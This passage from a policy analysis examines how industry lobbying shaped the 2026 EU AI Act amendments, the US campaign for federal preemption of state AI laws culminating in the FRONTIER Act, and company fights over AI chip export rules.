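| Tools that make sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
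| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No change | No change |

Compared with the 2024 Act, the new law is easier for companies in seven rows, harder in one and the same in one. Compared with the Commission's proposal, it is easier in three, harder in five and the same in one. Companies therefore won overall, but they did worse in the legislature than with the Commission. This fits Dür and colleagues' finding that business fares worse in the EU when Parliament shares the power to legislate, though Parliament was not always the stricter side on this law.

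Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had matched three AI Act changes to industry requests. The delay survived in full, and the wider use of sensitive data survived with somewhat tighter wording. The European Union dropped the proposed exemption from registration but deleted two items from the registration form. One was the company's short summary of why it thinks its system isn't high-risk, which was probably the most useful item for an outside critic. National authorities can still ask for the company's full assessment.

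Postponing the high-risk duties also lets more AI systems avoid them indefinitely. Under the Act, a system already on sale when the duties start does not have to meet them until its maker significantly changes the design. According to the preamble to the 2026 law, the maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. Under the original dates, a company that launched a tool for screening job applicants in October 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it can keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Tools intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

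Companies did not get everything they wanted on timing. CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the duties, but the fixed dates don't guarantee that. If the standards for hiring tools came out in June 2027, their makers would have six months. Under the Commission's version, however, the rules for sensitive uses could have started earlier than the fixed dates, in June 2027, if the Commission had confirmed in December 2026 that everything was ready.

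The dispute that nearly stopped the deal concerned AI in products. Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament adviser who worked on the original Act, describes it in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026). Parliament wanted to take all the regulated product sectors out of the Act, arguing that manufacturers already faced heavy regulation, and have the Commission add AI requirements to each sector's own law later. Most governments were unsympathetic. But the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, took up industry's case, lobbied other governments and the Commission directly, and won the support of France and Italy.

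Machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the Act. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the other sectors have to comply. So machine makers mostly moved to a different law, although they could still benefit if the Commission writes weaker requirements.

The product makers also got two less noticed concessions. One narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. The other requires the Commission to lift particular AI Act requirements by August 2027 where a product's own law gives equal protection. In the European Union's side-by-side version of the negotiating texts, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the preamble's explanation of this power appears only in the agreed draft,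 not in the positions of the Commission, Parliament or the Council. That suggests negotiators devised it as a compromise for the eleven sectors that stayed in. Its value to companies will depend on how the Commission uses it.

Legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual deepfakes, in millions of cases according to Caroli. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks it if it sells a tool for that purpose, or if its general-purpose tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Offenders face the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

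This is the clearest new duty for large developers in the law, and it came from a public outcry that lobbyists had not planned for. Caroli adds that the left, a minority in Parliament, used much of its bargaining power on the ban and counted on governments to protect the rest of the Act. The gamble nearly failed over machinery and the other product sectors. The ban may therefore have made the industrial concessions easier to win.

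### Did the rules on general-purpose models move?

The 2026 law did not change Articles 51 to 55, which set the threshold and the developers' obligations for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that legislators neither suspended nor deferred these rules. The Commission's power to fine model developers also took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026.

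Legislators did change one related provision, which had let the Commission formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission can now only publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval was unnecessary. The change may help Meta slightly, because it removes a tool that the Commission might have used to extend the code beyond the companies that signed it. But developers that sign can still rely on the code to show that they comply.

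Large developers did get a different supervisor for some products. The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A company like Google will deal with one office on these products instead of authorities in up to 27 countries, which it probably prefers. The office can also enter business premises, examine records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission had proposed to define these powers itself later, but legislators wrote them into the law.

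The large technology companies usually thought of as incumbents are still subject to all the duties written specifically for them, and now face a new ban as well. The delay helped them wherever they sell high-risk systems, but it also helped banks, recruitment firms and makers of medical devices. Machinery was the only industry moved out of the Act and into another law, and it has far more to do with German manufacturing than with Silicon Valley.

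### What caused the delay

Legislators' official reason, given in the law's preamble, was that technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, it has to guess what a requirement such as adequate accuracy means for its product. Caroli, who is critical of the industry's wider demands, writes that the August 2026 date was widely considered unworkable.

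But late standards can't be the whole explanation. The standards had already missed a deadline when more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act in July 2025. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. The Commission could also have proposed a shorter delay or written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are late. And late standards have little to do with the proposals on staff training and registration.

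Lobbying probably explains part of the difference. The companies had asked for the start date to depend on the standards, and the Commission's proposal worked the same way. That is better evidence of influence than a request for delay alone would be, although officials worried about late standards could easily have had the same idea. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also count 38 meetings between Meta and members of the three groups on the right of Parliament in the current term, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous term. These meetings came too late to shape much of the proposal, and the two organisations don't show that they changed any votes.

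Several *member states* were slow to appoint their own authorities, so governments helped create the problem they later cited as a reason for delay. Some also wanted lighter rules. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June 2025, and Merz's intervention a year later is the best-documented case in this round of one politician changing a provision. But Merz was lobbying on behalf of manufacturers that had already been pressing for the change, so they share the credit with him.

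*US pressure* has the weakest support in the text. The Trump administration had attacked European rules on technology companies, and in April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice. If that pressure had decided the outcome, legislators would have cut the rules on general-purpose models first, because those fall mostly on American companies. Legislators left those rules alone. The pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to offer a concession, and a delay to the high-risk rules was easier to defend at home.

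Caroli places the amendment within a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, which followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The 2024 elections had moved Parliament to the right, and in the 2026 negotiations Parliament was the most vocal in raising industry's concerns about products. The high-risk rules would probably have been delayed somewhat even without lobbying, since few officials wanted to enforce duties that nobody could yet explain. Lobbying and the new majority better explain the length of the delay and the other changes that came with it.

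### Complaints from both sides

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Caroli also describes both sides as frustrated, though she considers the final outcome reasonably balanced.

Complaints from both industry and rights groups don't show that legislators struck a fair balance. Both expect more negotiations and have good reason to ask for more. They also judge the law against different baselines. Industry groups compare it with what they requested, including a longer wait for standards and a way out of the Act for every product sector. Rights groups compare it with the Act as legislators passed it in 2024, and by that measure they lost ground almost everywhere except on sexual images.

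The other five changes that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl examined are in a separate proposal on data, which has no deadline. Caroli expects it to matter more for AI than the amendment to the Act. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. They want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, one of the technology companies' main requests, but they still need Parliament's agreement.

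## The campaign to override US state AI laws

Since 2025 the technology industry's main goal in Washington has been federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters have tried a budget bill, the annual defence bill, an executive order, a White House framework and two versions of a House bill. States remain free to regulate AI, and several have passed new laws in the meantime.

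Companies argue that a patchwork of state rules is expensive and slows the spread of AI. In November 2025, the trade association CCIA, which had asked Connecticut's governor for a veto, published an estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

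Each attempt has had a different effect on the states and offered a different amount of federal regulation in return:

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | New federal duties for developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Ban on enforcement for ten years, later five | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Ban on state AI regulation | None announced | Republican leaders left it out |
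| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | None | In force, but no court ruling against a state |
| White House framework, March 2026 | One national standard instead | Light ones, for Congress to write | No law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override in three subject areas, with no end date | The same, plus licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Not passed; sponsor proposed a floor in November |

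### The budget bill

The ban that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions, and it contained no federal safety rules. Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, stresses that such a moratorium differs from preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones. A moratorium pauses the states' power and need not put anything in its place.

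Supporters put the ban in the budget bill because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. A budget bill's provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged senators to pass the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the *New York Times* as "too blunt an instrument".

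State officials from both parties led the opposition. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, followed by 260 state legislators from all 50 states in early June. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Republican leaders to drop the ban. The governors' letter probably mattered most, because Republicans were passing the budget bill without Democratic votes and could lose only three of their own senators.

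Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the decisive senator. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and Blackburn had long sponsored bills on children's safety online. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban on state AI laws that exempted laws on both subjects, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups objected that companies could use the burden condition to attack the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state laws.

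On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban, which had no chance once the deal collapsed. Forty-seven Democrats and four Republicans would have been enough to remove it, and three Republicans, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, were already against it, so the fight was probably close until its last day.

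The vote also doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. An AI bill posted on Sen. Blackburn's office website by March 2026 includes a section on preemption. Blackburn objected to giving up state protections without getting something in return, so a trade remained possible.

### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republicans tried again in the autumn of 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. President Trump supported them, declaring in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the plan, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked it.

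In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill was not the best place for the provision, and leaders left it out. *Protect State-Level AI Regulation*, a page on the campaign site 5 Calls, attributes the provision's poor prospects to substantial opposition. Congress held no separate vote on it, so the evidence about who stopped it is weaker than for the budget bill. Republican leaders needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass the defence bill, so they had good reason to drop anything that might delay it.

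Trump then acted without Congress. The president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. It instructed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to identify burdensome state laws, and states with "onerous" ones would lose access to the federal broadband money left over after they had paid for new networks. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to set out when federal law overrides state rules on what AI models tell people. *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself* (Brodkin, 2025) gives as the reason that Congress had not yet created a national standard.

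A year later the order had achieved little in law:

- The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026 and joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April. Legislators replaced the Colorado law before any court ruled on it.
- The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported that it had not appeared by then. In a letter posted by Rep. Evans's office, members of Congress had urged the department to look at Colorado's law, among others.
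- The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. By then Colorado had already repealed that law. EPIC, the privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

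The order affected politics more than the law, but its political effect was probably small. It may have hurried Colorado's legislators, and the White House pressed for the withdrawal of an AI transparency bill in Utah. But Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Connecticut and Illinois passed major AI bills in 2026. The threat to broadband money may have discouraged other states from introducing bills. Nobody has measured this, and legislative records don't show bills that were never introduced.

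### Federal rules in exchange

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a law that would create a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the plan "light on protection". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach could lead to lawsuits. The recommendations had no legal force, and an ordinary bill needed the votes of at least seven Democratic senators even if every Republican supported it. Jung, of TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of heavy technology regulation, concluded that overriding state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise.

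Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already spent months looking for a Democratic partner when Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, she said the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had convinced her that Congress needed to act. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

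The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a list from Trahan's office of the state laws affected. It included the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, get outside audits twice a year and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year for three years.

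The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association, praised the draft. AI safety groups objected mainly to the override. Brad Carson, who helps run the Public First network and leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling. Carson's group had started running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation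 bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. The bill would require much more of the largest developers than any state law does (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Those that had spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or release.

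The bill would also bring back requirements for outside audits and for reporting a stolen model even if nobody is hurt, two duties that companies had mostly escaped in California and New York. Its main fines reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

Companies would also gain some protection. The emergency power would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. A new under secretary would write the minimum standards for safety plans through notice and comment, which would give companies another chance to soften them.

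Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a press release republished by Capitol Releases. Trahan's office quoted praise from nine organisations, but the trade association CCIA was not among them. The July version doesn't look as if trade associations dictated it, even though it included the override they had wanted most.

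Section 9(b) of the July bill contains that override. No state could "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that put "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force, but the sponsors meant to override those too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* published by Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets.

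The July clause covered fewer subjects than the June draft but had no three-year limit. It would have protected anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties would have applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state could not have required a safety plan from a developer just below that threshold, even though the federal duties would not have applied to that developer. A state might still have been able to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not clearly a rule on disclosure, audits or incident reports.

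### The move to a floor

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption. Under this approach, the FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. The Center for American Progress points to the Clean Air Act as a model, because states can go beyond its federal standards. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the table shows the probable effect on several kinds of state law.

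| State measure | July clause | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Blocked | Survive where stricter than the federal duty |
| Yearly audits of developers below the federal thresholds | Blocked | Probably allowed |
| Shorter deadlines for reporting incidents | Blocked | Allowed |
| Injury lawsuits under general state law | Allowed | Allowed |
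| Chatbot rules that protect children | Allowed | Allowed |
| Notices from employers and lenders that use AI | Allowed | Allowed |

Much depends on how courts decide whether one law is "more protective" than another. New York's maximum fine is lower than the federal bill's, but a New York state office can impose reporting duties that Congress never considered. If the test applies to each provision separately, New York keeps its stricter rules and loses its weaker ones. If it applies to each law as a whole, judges would have to weigh fines against reporting powers, and companies would have good reason to sue.

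A floor gives companies much less of what they asked for. They would still have to follow every stricter state law, and they would also face federal audits. Their remaining benefit would be political, since state legislators might feel less need to pass safety laws once a strong national one existed, though the bill would not stop them from doing so.

By early December the House had not passed the bill. The Speaker had referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

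### The trip to Austin

The best-documented example of industry access to the people working on these bills is a trip to Austin, Texas, in May 2026. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, an article for the investigative site Sludge, that the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides there for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that were lobbying for federal preemption. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to third-ranking House Republican Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force.

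Obernolte and Trahan released their draft four days after the aides returned, but the timing is poor evidence that the trip shaped the text. Shaw names neither of their offices, and the two had been negotiating for months. The draft is 269 pages long and dated 2 June, two days after the trip ended, which left very little time to write it after the trip.

This kind of access could have mattered more later, when the same offices had to decide whether to advance the bill. But the sponsors' changes went against what the companies wanted. According to Shaw, ITI and its members wanted a federal framework with voluntary safety standards and limited liability for developers. The July bill had mandatory standards and outside audits, and the November summary dropped most of the override. Access may still have helped companies in ways the text does not show, for instance by persuading leaders not to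 schedule a vote. Nobody has published evidence of that.

### When no federal law is a win

The companies have failed to get state laws overridden, but Congress has also failed to regulate the companies, which suits some of them. On the invented strictness scale used earlier, having no law scores 0 and laws like California's and New York's score about 4. Suppose the FRONTIER Act scores 8. A company that wants no rules would do best under the 2025 moratorium, which would put it at 0. If Congress does nothing, the company stays at about 4. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the company ends up at 8, even if the act completely overrides state law.

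That company lost 4 points when the moratorium failed and avoids losing 4 if the FRONTIER Act fails. Its best strategy after July 2026 would be to praise the idea of a national standard and let this bill fail. A company that wants one predictable rulebook, or that hopes customers will trust audited models more, might prefer the bill. Either company could publicly support "a federal framework".

The demand for preemption can also block federal safety rules. Republicans who want an override will not accept new duties without one, and many Democrats and safety groups will not accept an override that weakens the states. Both sides could support audits of frontier developers and still pass nothing. The lack of a federal safety law is therefore partly a result of the campaign, but this doesn't show that companies planned it. Congress also rarely passed technology laws before the campaign began.

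Companies that wanted state AI laws overridden face more of them now than in May 2025, when the House first approved the moratorium. California, New York, Connecticut and Illinois have all adopted major AI laws since then. This fits the Washington studies' finding that whoever defends existing policy, in this case the states, has an advantage.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which Smith links to the coming change of control. But share prices are an unreliable measure of expected AI policy, and the losses may also have reflected votes against data centres in dozens of towns on election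 night.

Committee chairs and leaders decide which bills get a vote, so Obernolte will need Democratic leaders to bring his bill to the House floor, as well as a Democratic partner to sponsor it. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. If the parties do not agree, state laws stay in force, which favours supporters of those laws.

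Trahan announced the floor 16 days after the election, which may have strengthened her bargaining position. Safety groups had been demanding something like it since June, so she might have made the change anyway. Obernolte and other Republicans have less reason to accept it, because it gives up the uniform standard that they and the White House wanted.

Companies still have bargaining power. A bill that Trump will sign probably needs some limit on state laws, and Democrats who want federal audits may accept a narrow or temporary one. But companies would have to concede more than in 2025, when the House voted to suspend state laws for ten years and asked developers for nothing in return. Each new state law also makes a single national standard more valuable to companies, and so makes it harder for them to reject a deal that includes audits.

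## Fights between companies over chip exports and copyright

Large companies are on both sides of the fights over chip exports and copyright, whereas fights over state AI laws and federal preemption mostly set AI companies against safety groups, consumer groups and state officials. Nvidia wants to sell chips in as many countries as it can, while Anthropic wants tighter limits and American cloud companies compete with foreign buyers for a limited supply. AI developers want to train models on books, songs and news articles without paying, and the companies that own those works want to be paid. The results can't be wins or losses for industry as a whole, but they help show which opponents AI companies find hardest to beat.

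### Limits on chip sales worldwide

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the limits to most of the world. Under its AI Diffusion Rule, 18 close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country faced a cap of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to 2027. The rule also covered the weights of AI models and set security standards for storing chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS presented the rule as a response to "serious circumvention" of its existing controls.

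The companies' positions matched their commercial interests. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales in more than 100 countries, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Oracle, a cloud company, attacked it before BIS had published it. Microsoft first said it could comply, then in February asked the Trump administration to drop the caps and keep the security standards. Anthropic supported the rule and in April asked BIS to tighten it by reducing the number of chips that capped countries could buy without a licence. It cited national security, but limits on foreign buyers would also have left more chips for American developers.

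Nvidia and the cloud companies won their fight against the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the agency's reasons, including the burden on industry and the anger of trading partners placed in a "second tier". These were largely the companies' arguments, but foreign governments had made some of them too.

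Trump's trade policy explains the withdrawal better than the public comments do, because BIS was still accepting comments until 15 May. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and during that visit Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi company, Humain. The rule would have limited such deals. A new president who wanted to sell American technology abroad would probably have dropped it even without much lobbying, though the companies' complaints gave him a domestic reason.

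### Sales to China and priority for American buyers

Trump was stricter on China at first. In April 2025 his officials required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just within the earlier limits, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company said the government would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The licences were worth less to Nvidia than they seemed, because Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

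That autumn some of Nvidia's largest customers opposed it over chip exports. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have required chip makers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported it. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the White House opposed it and congressional leaders left it out of the final text in December. They also dropped the override of state AI laws from the bill, so the difficulty of changing the law helped Nvidia while hurting other AI companies.

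Days later Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, if the government received a 25% share. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule published in the Federal Register and effective on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial for licence applications for such chips with case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the US raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time, which is how the government collects its share.

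Nvidia won the right to apply for licences to sell H200 chips to China, on conditions that favour American buyers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that it will send China no more than half the computing power it ships to customers in the United States. It must also certify that filling Chinese orders will not take manufacturing capacity away from American ones. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act had lost in Congress, but a weaker form of what they wanted appeared in the rule a month later. The notice is not evidence that their lobbying caused this.

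Anthropic lost outright on the H200. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the chip to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Security officials did a little better, because they kept the next generation of chips, Blackwell, from being cleared for sale to China. According to press reports, before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, senior advisers including Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged him not to offer Blackwell chips to China.

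### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia through the cloud. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling cloud computing power was not an export. The rules therefore initially favored cloud companies.

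In May 2026, BIS clarified that Chinese-owned companies need licences for advanced chips even when they operate outside China, a requirement that dated from 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia welcomed this as confirmation of how it already vetted customers, according to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*. But the guidance did not stop data centres that weren't Chinese-owned from renting chips to Chinese customers.

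The rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Its main terms, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets them out, are:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or an embargoed country.
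- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling.

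American cloud companies fare better than Nvidia under this rule. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian company that wants 10,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Johor now has to apply for a licence. Microsoft could buy the same chips for a site next door without one, unless it meant to rent more than about 760 of them to Chinese firms. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, highlighted this exemption as a benefit to the large American cloud companies. These companies still lose some Chinese business, though Stan reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

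The same notice formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025. Companies had nearly all the benefit of repeal from that point, so a count of final rules would date their win to the wrong year.

### Why the rule came when it did

In early November Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the department's remote access rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing a long-expected rule that could help the department answer its critics, so the scandal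 probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents.

Trump's trade policy may explain the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

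The Treasury and the National Security Council then took over from the Commerce Department. BIS (2026) said in its press release that they had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. This is good evidence that security officials prevailed over Commerce, the department that deals most with exporters.

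BIS also issued the rule without the usual prior notice and comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already binds them. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider challenging the 12-million threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. Comments most often succeed on details like these. Because there was no earlier draft, the docket cannot show whether cloud companies asked for their exemption or officials thought of it themselves.

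The table summarises where the companies stood. The last row infers their interests from the rule's text.

| Decision | Nvidia | Cloud companies | Anthropic | Who did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Opposed it | Microsoft and Oracle opposed the caps | Supported it and wanted it tighter | Anthropic |
| Withdrawal of the rule, May 2025 | Wanted it | Wanted the caps gone | Had asked BIS to keep the rule | Nvidia and cloud companies |
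| GAIN AI Act, dropped December 2025 | Opposed it | Microsoft and Amazon supported it | Supported it | Nvidia |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Wanted them | Microsoft and Amazon had wanted US orders filled first | Opposed them | Nvidia, with conditions |
| Limits on remote use, November 2026 | Loses some overseas sales | Lose some Chinese customers but keep easier access to chips in five countries | Gains if Chinese rivals have less computing power | Anthropic, and cloud companies in part |

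Nvidia did best in the three decisions made while Trump wanted to sell chips abroad, and worse when security officials were in charge. Opposition from Microsoft and Amazon did not stop it. That fits the Washington studies, in which senior officials' support mattered more than money. Nvidia's lobbying may still have helped win Trump's support, through Huang's meetings with him. That support has lasted. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang was back as chief executive by 29 November after Trump vouched for him.

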